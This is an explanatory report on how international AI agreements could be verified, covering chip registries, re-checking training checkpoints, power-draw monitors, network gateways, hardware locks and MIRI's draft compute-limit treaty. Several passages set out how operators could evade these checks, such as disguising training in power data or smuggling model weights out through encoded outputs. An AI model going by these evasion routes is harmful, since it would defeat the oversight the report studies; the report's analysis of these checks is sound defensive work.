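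The people who build, wire and run a small site may reveal it even if sensors miss it. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three informants exposed the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million. An engineer in a secret government programme would take much greater risks and might have no safe way to contact an inspector. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews with staff, so that talking to inspectors does not single anyone out.

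### Old chips, Chinese chips and small sites

Older chips are the hardest to bring into the system. Nvidia first offered location checks on its Blackwell chips, which have better security features, and in December 2025 it was still considering whether to extend the checks to earlier generations. It takes more than a year for new designs to make up most of the chips in use. Governments could retire older chips or fit them with secure cases, but they would have to find the chips first.

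Better algorithms also keep old chips useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If so, 1,700 chips could do next year what takes 5,000 today, and 560 could do it the year after. With a million declared chips, inspectors would have to raise their sample from about 600 today to 1,800 next year and 5,400 the year after to keep a 95% chance of noticing that enough chips for this work were missing.

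For chips made in China, the United States would depend on Chinese designs and factory records. Nvidia's software does not cover Huawei's chips. Each government would also worry that the other's location system contained a back door, as China's regulator did with Nvidia's H20. According to The Decoder, Nvidia denies that its products contain back doors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location software would be open to the chip's owner and separate from the chip's computing work. A private cloud company might accept that assurance, but an army would probably want its own engineers to examine the design and every update.

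Secret chip production is a smaller worry for now. Scher and Thiergart think states could prevent it for years by tracking the specialised lithography machines it needs.

Developers can also spread a training run across many small sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a state divides 100,000 chips among 20 data centres and the run costs 30% more. A government trying to evade an agreement could easily pay that, so a registry covering only the largest sites would miss the run.

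Spreading the chips across 20 sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. If each site has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors find at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The chance is much lower if the sites are all hidden in the same way, for example if all are too small for satellites to distinguish from ordinary data centres.

### What access can and cannot solve

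Access helps most once inspectors know where to go. With permission to enter, they can count old chips by hand, watch chips leave a Chinese factory and search a suspicious building. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspections could start immediately, while secure location checks will take years. The obstacle is political, because some chips will be in military buildings that no state wants a rival to enter.

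Even if inspectors may enter any building, they still need to know which one to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection at short notice, but a member must first suspect a particular site. Inspectors also cannot recreate accurate records for chips that smugglers have already sold under false names. For these problems, governments still depend on intelligence and informants.

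An incomplete count can still limit what a state can do in secret. Suppose the records for a state's chips leave at most 20,000 H200s unaccounted for. Under the assumptions used earlier for chip sales to China, those chips would need almost four years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. With 100,000, the run would take about 290 days. More accurate records would therefore give the other parties more time to discover the run.

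## Checking what a known data centre computes

An accurate count of a state's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not what it used them for. It could use the same H200s for three months to answer customers' questions or to train a model that an agreement forbids. Inspectors could find out which by examining the operator's models, data and code, but few companies and no army would let them. Two reports from July 2025 examine how an operator could prove that it followed the rules without revealing any of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, breaks the problem into parts and lists methods for each. Harack and colleagues describe a system that combines monitoring devices in data centres with a shared data centre for running tests.

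### Declared and undeclared use

An operator first confidentially declares its AI data centres and the large jobs it has run on them. Baker and colleagues identify four ways it could still break the rules. It could lie about a declared job. It could describe a job truthfully and hope nobody notices that the job breaks a rule. It could run an undeclared job on chips that inspectors know about. Or it could use chips at a hidden site, which inspectors would have to find by the methods in the previous section.

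A cheat will choose whichever of these kinds of violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of three kinds but only 20% of the fourth, the real chance of detection is about 20%. Better tests of declared jobs therefore help little if an operator can easily run undeclared ones.

The plan covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. This spares universities and small companies from inspection, but it also means the plan covers less of the danger each year as algorithms improve.

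### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each is meant to cover all four kinds of violation, so that a state could still rely on the others if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of the code and data it ran | Fullest view of what the chip did | Skilled attackers may defeat it, and insecure chips are expensive to replace |
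| Network taps | Devices on the cables copy samples of the data passing between chips | Some versions fit existing equipment | Nobody has fully solved how to check the samples against the declared job |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, heat or other physical signals | Independent of the operator's chips and software | Rough estimates |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Quick to start | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
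| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about declared work | Quick to start | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Needs no consent | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The six layers are not fully independent. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. But if all three sent their data to the same computer for analysis and the operator had compromised it, the chance could fall to zero.

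Methods that rely on people could begin soonest. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 20 people it would be 18%. A government could limit how many people know and choose them for loyalty, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

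To protect informants, the operator would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. There each employee could read the parts of the employer's declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who knew nothing of a secret project might still notice that the declaration listed 4,000 chips for her team, which had used 2,000.

### One training run, from start to check

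Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H200s for 90 days under an agreement that limits the size of training runs. During the run, it saves 1,000 successive copies of the weights, called checkpoints. It keeps the checkpoints, the training data and the code, and sends the inspectors a hash of each file. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents. It does not reveal the contents, but any change to the file would produce a different hash, so the company cannot rewrite its records later.

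Sealed meters record the chips' power use, and network taps may copy some of the traffic between servers. The taps can keep only samples because a link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

The inspectors then choose some checkpoints at random. The company loads these, with the training data used after each one, onto a trusted cluster, which is a small set of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors check that the computers work properly, and the company ensures that only the agreed results leave the cluster. The cluster repeats the training from each chosen checkpoint to the next and compares the resulting weights with the company's.

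Re-running 30 of 1,000 segments takes about 3% of the computing that the whole run took. If the company has falsified a tenth of the segments, the inspectors have a 96% chance of re-running at least one falsified segment. If it has falsified only one, they have a 3% chance, so they also need tests that take less computing and that they can apply to every segment.

Even honest runs do not match perfectly when repeated. Chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Inspectors must tolerate these small differences without missing real violations. In the few training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

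A match shows that the declared steps lead to the declared weights, but the company could still have faked a training history that passes the test. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, so that the company cannot choose either to suit a false record. They can also check whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the data most recently used to train it, as real models do. These tests are rules of thumb, and researchers have tried them only in limited experiments.

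The last step is to test whether the model complies with the agreement. The trusted cluster can calculate how many operations the run needed, or run a capability evaluation on the finished weights, and release only a pass or fail result. The inspectors can keep their questions secret so that the company cannot prepare the model for them. Fixed software could run the tests, but it might miss something its developers had not expected. Human auditors could follow up on odd results, though they would learn more of the company's secrets. Once AI auditors are reliable enough, they might do the same work and have their memories wiped afterwards.

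Passing a test also means little if the company then deploys a different model. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to four years to develop a way to prove that a company trained, tested and deployed the same model. Companies could report their own test results within a year, but those reports alone would give very little confidence.

### Adding up the computing

Re-running samples can confirm that the declared run took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. For this, inspectors compare the chip time available with the chip time that the declared work needed:

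chip-hours needed = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves. The 10,000 chips in the example provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 40% utilisation, a declared run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP would use all of them.

If the company's engineers had secretly reached 50%, they would finish in 17.3 million chip-hours and have a fifth of the time left, enough for another 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. With the 600,000 H200s from the earlier example of a deal with China, the spare fifth would be enough for 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly half of that deal's 10^27 limit.

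Inspectors could close the gap by assuming 50% for everyone, but an honest company that reached only 40% would then seem to be hiding a fifth of its computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help such companies become more efficient, but a government might object to helping a rival this way.

A simpler version is possible where inspectors trust the owner of the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's total computation from the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the time they were active. Providers would report the totals to the US Commerce Department twice a year. This would suit American cloud companies in the Gulf better than data centres owned by the Chinese state.

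### How much a power meter can tell

Every operation uses energy, so a meter that the operator cannot tamper with gives a separate estimate of the total number of operations. But the energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the chip's settings, and the operator controls both. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much computing this uncertainty could conceal. They express it as a share of the most computing the machine could have done in the declared type of arithmetic.

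In the worst case the share is 116%, so the meter rules out almost nothing. The share can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster type of arithmetic. The worst case assumes that everything favours the cheat at once, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a way to schedule the work that would hide at least 41%. The share falls to 5.9% if inspectors can re-run the declared work under the conditions they observed and can impose further restrictions on the operator.

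That is a large improvement, but 5.9% of a very large data centre is still a lot of computing power. If the same shares applied to a million H200s, hidden work could reach 10^27 FLOP in 28 days at 41%, or in 196 days at 5.9%. The lower share would give inspectors more time but would not make a run of that size impossible.

Inspectors can also look for patterns in the power use, since training and answering questions load a chip differently. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 chip with a small model of 168 million weights. Kimpson clamped a probe to the chip's power cable and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. Software learned those patterns and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden work.

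The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden within ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier systems, which learned from examples of training instead, reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% on one disguise that was not among those examples. Kimpson did not test that disguise, so his results do not show that his method would handle it better.

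At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the readings, and Kimpson did not test a probe on several chips. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may be innocent. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions before anyone alleges a violation.

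The original recording is the weak point. If it leaves out a permitted type of work, the software raises constant alarms and the inspectors know something is wrong. But if the operator slips some training into it, the software can miss later training and raise no alarm. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording and to test the monitor regularly with work they know is training. The recording also needs to cover several days, because when he used a short recording from a single day, the software flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

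A probe on every chip would be a burden, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a single power meter for a whole building. When many chips train one model, they calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm.

In their simulation, two readings a second were enough for the meter to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of the eight ways they tried to hide the rhythm, one worked, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Inspectors who watched for a whole day still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

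An 87% chance of detection within a day would exceed the two thirds required for deterrence in the first section's main example. Inspectors would also have time to act, because a large training run lasts for months. But all the power data came from a computer model, and nobody has confirmed the result in a real data centre with many chips. Machines that do other work in a similar rhythm would also trigger false alarms.

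### Checking a model in use

Some agreements would cover how companies use their models as well as how they train them. To check this, inspectors can sample the questions put to a model and ask the declared model the same questions on a trusted server. A different answer suggests that the company used another model or altered the output.

Researchers have developed this method mainly to prevent theft. Someone who had taken over a server could smuggle out a model's weights by encoding them in the model's choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) tested re-checking on four open models, the largest with 30 billion weights. For that model, the check cut the amount of information a thief could hide in the output by more than 99.5%, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200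 days.

Those figures are for a service with modest traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply a similar rate of leakage to a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity. Such a cluster outputs so much text that even the small remaining leak could be used to move a one-terabyte model out in under three days. The same leak would let an operator extract the results of a secret training run.

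A patient thief could also keep mismatches within the range that honest traffic produces. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore add up weak evidence over many answers instead of judging each one alone. Their method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that honest traffic stays as it was during calibration.

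The better remedy is to eliminate mismatches that occur without cheating. Baker and colleagues think this is feasible when a model is answering questions, and they list a fix for each source of random variation they found. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has since published code that makes a large commercial model's calculations exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. If others adopt such code, any mismatch will be suspicious and inspectors will need far fewer samples.

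### A data centre that neither side controls

Harack and colleagues centre their scheme on a trusted cluster, a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement build, guard and inspect together. The cluster has to hold some of both sides' most valuable secrets at once.

In each ordinary data centre, a monitoring device produces hashes of the data and code in use and sends them to the inspectors. When the inspectors want to check a job, the operator encrypts the original files and sends them to the neutral data centre. Computers there recalculate the hashes to confirm that these are the files the job used, then run the inspectors' secret tests. The inspectors see the results but not the files, and the operator doesn't see the tests.

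One way to produce the hashes is with confidential computing, a security feature in some recent AI chips. It lets two parties combine encrypted data in a program that both have approved, and reveals only the result. This method could start soonest because the chips are already on sale. The UK's AI Security Institute has used the feature in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially.

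Baker and colleagues doubt that such features would withstand a determined government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. Chipmakers cannot fix some flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. Confidential computing is therefore good enough for a company that wants to cooperate, but provides only weak evidence that a state isn't cheating.

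The other way is to put the monitoring device on the network cables. Harack and colleagues prefer simple devices that do only this job, because the two sides could make them together in older factories, whereas nobody can examine every part of a modern AI chip without destroying it. They thought such devices might take as little as several months of focused work.

Cankaya and colleagues have produced a detailed design for a gateway that would sit on every cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world and record a hash of everything that passed. It would also remove places where an operator could hide a message, such as the exact timing of data packets. Each side would supply some of the components and use optical splitters to get its own copy of the light signal, so it could check the other side's components without trusting them.

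The inspectors could later ask for the data behind any hash. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The gateway stops the operator from taking the results of secret computing out of the building, but not from doing the computing inside. It also fails if the building has any other connection to the outside, so inspectors would still have to watch the site. The design needs a working prototype, and experts need to try to break it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

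States would also have to agree on when checks take place. An army may accept inspection of its records more readily after a delay, when they are less sensitive. If inspectors checked the 90-day run in the example with a one-week delay, they could still discover a violation in time to stop it, but if the operator insisted on three months, the weights would exist before the first check.

### Devices that can refuse to compute

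The methods described so far detect violations and leave governments to respond. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could also prevent violations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that accompanies each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could sign statements about what the chip had done, or stop the chip from running anything that broke the agreed rules. Baker and colleagues discuss a related version in which the chip slows down unless it regularly receives confirmation that its owner is complying.

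Inspectors may discover a forbidden model too late. Blocking would solve this problem because a locked chip would never have trained the model. The lock would also stay with the chip, so an operator would gain little by moving locked chips to a hidden site. States would still have to track older chips that have no lock.

A lock would also change the value of chips as an inducement. If a supplier could disable chips it had already delivered, those chips would count in the compliance formula as benefits that a buyer would lose by cheating. But the risk of losing them would also lead the buyer to pay less or refuse the chips, as China's suspicion of the H20 suggests.

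Each side would also worry that the other had built in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They think commercial designs would probably not be secure enough, and consider having international experts either review an existing design in detail or develop a new one together.

If the two blocs could not cooperate that closely, every instruction might pass through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly allow forbidden work. But either could lock the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so this design protects better against cheating than against sabotage.

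Each bloc could instead build the sealed case around the other's chips, since it would want the case to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have each bloc build the other's security processor, because a deliberate flaw in the processor might let the bloc that built it restrict the other's chips.

Even a device without flaws would give great power to whoever sets its rules. A government that controlled those rules could decide which countries and companies may build advanced AI. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement. Alternatively, inspectors could see each licence an operator issued for its chips but have no power to refuse it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that new rules should need the consent of a group of approvers, with a basic set of rules as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights.

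Requiring consent protects each state from the others but also lets one state prevent an update. A state that was happy with a weak limit on computing could keep it by withholding consent, even as algorithms improved.

### What exists now, and what could exist in five years

Most of these methods are still designs or small experiments.

| Method | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing | On sale in some AI chips; used in a government pilot |
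| Re-checking a model's answers | Tested on open models with up to 30 billion weights |
| Current probe for a single chip | Tested on one H200 |
| Power meter for a whole data centre | Simulated |
| Gateway that records hashes of all traffic | Designed |
| Neutral data centre | Proposed |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposed, though some components exist |

Harack and colleagues nevertheless expect that states could verify many kinds of agreement within a few years. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres need checking too. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which future treaties may have to regulate. A method that works in these conditions should also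 work in easier ones.

| Type of agreement | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Supplying AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | Joint work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
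| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to dangerous computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The table's "yes" for supplying chips means only that the sender can confirm they arrived. The sender must still accept some risk that the buyer will misuse them, which is the risk that a sale in return for restraint is supposed to remove. Checking how the buyer uses the chips requires the ability to verify rules for data centres, which is marked "no" for 2025. Better technology could therefore help a deal that trades chips for restraint more than the table suggests.

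The forecast for data centres also depends on a "serious effort". Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, enough to buy about 140 H100s at $30,000 each, and an expected $2–10 million for chip-based controls more generally in 2025. The 2026 experiments have made several methods more credible, particularly for monitoring power, but small teams ran them, and none involved a data centre whose operator was trying to deceive the researchers.

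Weapons stay near the bottom of the table because the scheme depends on features of data centres that weapons lack. A data centre stays in one place, and its owner can route all its traffic through a few monitored cables. A drone moves, may work without any connection, and can run on a small chip. Its owner could also change the software after an inspection, and the inspection itself might reveal how to defeat the drone.

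Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built inside shipping containers. Inspectors could check and seal a container before an army moved it to a secret location. That might help with the computers that a general staff uses to plan operations, but inspectors would still not know what the software inside a missile does.

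## A proposed treaty to halt AI development at a compute limit

An outright ban on large training runs would depend more than any other agreement on counting chips and checking data centres. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. In November 2025 its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty text of fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The treaty would be binding, have no end date, and rely on inspections. Aaron Scher and his three co-authors define ASI as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want states to hold off building it until researchers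 know how to do so safely, which the four think could take decades.

### The terms

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first two members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Any state could join the treaty, but the founders would decide whether to admit others to the council. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China claims the island as its own territory. Scher and his co-authors suggest that Taiwan accept the rules and admit inspectors without becoming a member, much as it does for nuclear material.

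| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The state reports the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned |

Many existing models are over the main limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24. Members could keep running these models, but the separate cap on further training would prevent them from improving the models much. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

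Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The latest draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s would exceed the limit. Members would have 120 days to declare their clusters and must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely.

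The research rules would cover better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would either ban a line of research or allow it under supervision. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or permanently disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The NPT requires only three months' notice and does not require a departing state to surrender or disable anything. North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it left.

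### How long a forbidden run takes

At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, an H100 contributes about 4 × 10^14 useful 16-bit operations a second, and N chips reach the limit in

10^24 / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

Scher and his co-authors assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which cuts the time by more than half.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP on the draft's assumptions |
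|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 hours |

The first row shows the reason for choosing 16 chips. Someone with an unregistered cluster could exceed the reporting threshold within weeks but would need years to complete a banned training run.

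With 1,000 hidden chips, a banned run takes about a month. Under the treaty's dispute procedure, an accused state has five days to explain itself and, if the council then calls for an inspection, another 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Even if the council decides at once, the procedure can take six days, so another state would have to become suspicious in the first three weeks for inspectors to arrive before the run ends. With 10,000 hidden chips, the run would be over before the explanation was due. A state could request an inspection without first asking for an explanation, but it would still need to know where to look.

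The treaty would lengthen the time available by making the hidden cluster itself a violation. A cheating state has to divert chips, equip a building, supply it with power and hire staff before it can start a run. That may take months, and each step could expose the cheating.

A declared data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could complete a banned training run overnight, and occasional inspections could miss it, so the draft treaty calls for continuous on-site monitoring. Any chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough must be switched off. Inspectors could also require slow cables between the chips. With 2025 algorithms, chips connected this way could still run finished models but could not train large new ones.

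States would register the largest clusters first, since these could finish a banned run soonest. They would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest would take until the second year. Under the draft's faster assumptions, clusters at most of these sizes would come under monitoring shortly before they could finish a banned run. But the treaty text gives states 120 days to find every covered cluster, which would be too short for the smallest under this schedule.

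Scher et al. estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If registration found all but 1% of the lower figure, the missing 1,000 chips could complete a banned training run in a month, provided that someone could bring them together. A state could also try to link 100 separate legal clusters of 16 chips each, which would finish such a run in 18 days if linking them did not slow training. The treaty forbids linking clusters in this way and restricts research on how to train across them.

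Destroying the world's AI chips would give inspectors far more time, since a state that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. Scher and his co-authors considered this but decided that keeping the benefits of existing AI was worth having less warning of cheating.

### Chips as the reward for membership

The treaty's main inducements are supervised use of existing models and access to chips. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. In a post about states that stay outside, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds further inducements. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Outsiders would face sanctions, bans on exporting their AI services to members, and possible sabotage of forbidden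 projects.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement also makes access to chips depend on membership, but its members could train models of any size if they regulated the work. Under MIRI's draft, the suppliers would have to stop at the compute limit as well. The chips would be easier to take back than those sold in an ordinary export deal, because they would be kept in declared buildings under foreign inspection.

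How far this deters cheating depends on what a government believes about superintelligence. If it agrees with MIRI that ASI would kill everyone, it has nothing to gain from building it, and under the compliance formula no inspectors are needed. A government that expects to control ASI may see it as a route to lasting military dominance. Suppose the benefit of membership is 20 and the penalty for cheating is 30, reflecting the risk of losing data centres in an attack. If the gain from cheating is also 30, inspectors need a 38% chance of catching the cheat in time. If the gain is 300, they need 86%, and doubling the benefit lowers that only to 81%. The inducements would therefore work best on states that want AI services and could not build ASI anyway, and would do much less to restrain a great power that expects to control ASI.

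### Why better algorithms erode the limit

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models each year. Scher and his co-authors use the rate given earlier, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

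Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gain at a much smaller scale. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining the published model designs and public training data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

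The table shows what each rate would do to a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

| Years from now | Compute needed, if it falls threefold a year | Time on 16 H100s at that rate | Time on 16 H100s at 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 31 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days | 9 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7 days | 10 weeks |

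After five years at the faster rate, the run would no longer need to be reported, and a developer who used the full 10^24 FLOP would get results that take about 240 times as much compute today. Even at the slower rate, an unregistered cluster could do in ten weeks what now takes it five years.

There is evidence that AI progress sped up sharply in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures for pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and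 by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A compute limit would have stopped some of this improvement. Loss falls when developers use more compute and when they use it more efficiently, and OpenAI's curve does not separate the two effects. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and extra compute at once. But a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

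The backlog explanation still leaves a risk for a treaty. If ideas can pile up for two years and then take effect together, they could also pile up during a halt. The first state to cheat, or to resume when the halt ended, could then use all of them.

A compute limit might also slow algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Developers held below 10^24 would lose part of that gain and might never notice that the technique was worth pursuing. The threefold estimate may therefore be too high under the treaty, but the limit could last decades without a rule on research only if the estimate were far too high.

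AI companies have begun to discuss limits based on loss instead of compute. Since loss measures the result of pretraining, a limit on it would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient. But it would not cover reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined scale of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, lists this gap among the problems with a loss limit. MIRI's compute limits cover reinforcement learning because the draft counts every process that changes a model's weights as training.

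According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that laboratories under a pretraining limit could use the time to find better training methods. MIRI argues for restricting research because of the same concern. Scher and his co-authors say such restrictions would normally be a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a compute limit from becoming meaningless.

### Can inspectors verify a ban on research?

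The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher and his co-authors estimate from the contributor lists of six leading models that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and they think only hundreds of these are critical. Inspectors would need to hold about 40 interviews each working day to interview all 5,000 twice a year. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences equally often would take 560 interviews each working day.

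American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. Under the governance team's plan, the coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer research, so that states outside the treaty would find it harder to hire them. A programme set up in 1994 did something similar for Soviet weapons scientists.

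Inspecting training runs would provide a second check on restricted research. Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code before the run. An unfamiliar method would probably mean that someone had done restricted research. However, a developer who kept a discovery for a secret project would never submit it for inspection.

Research also needs much less compute than training the models it improves. At the speed assumed above, one H100 could complete a run of 10^19 FLOP, the largest that Patel and Han used, in about seven hours. A small team with unregistered chips could run hundreds of such experiments a year. Some ideas would look useless at that scale, as Davidson's argument implies, but not all would. Work on improving data would be particularly hard to police, because collecting and filtering web pages for a search engine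 is much the same work.

Scher and his co-authors expect determined intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, but admit that the agencies could miss one with a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Even large programmes may be hard to detect fully. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons after joining the convention that banned them, and Western governments learned the full scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

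Even invited outsiders can find it hard to tell how fast AI research is moving. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic stopped METR from publishing most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. American and Chinese inspectors would need to see similar material about each other's researchers, and both governments would have to consider what the other could do with it if the treaty collapsed.

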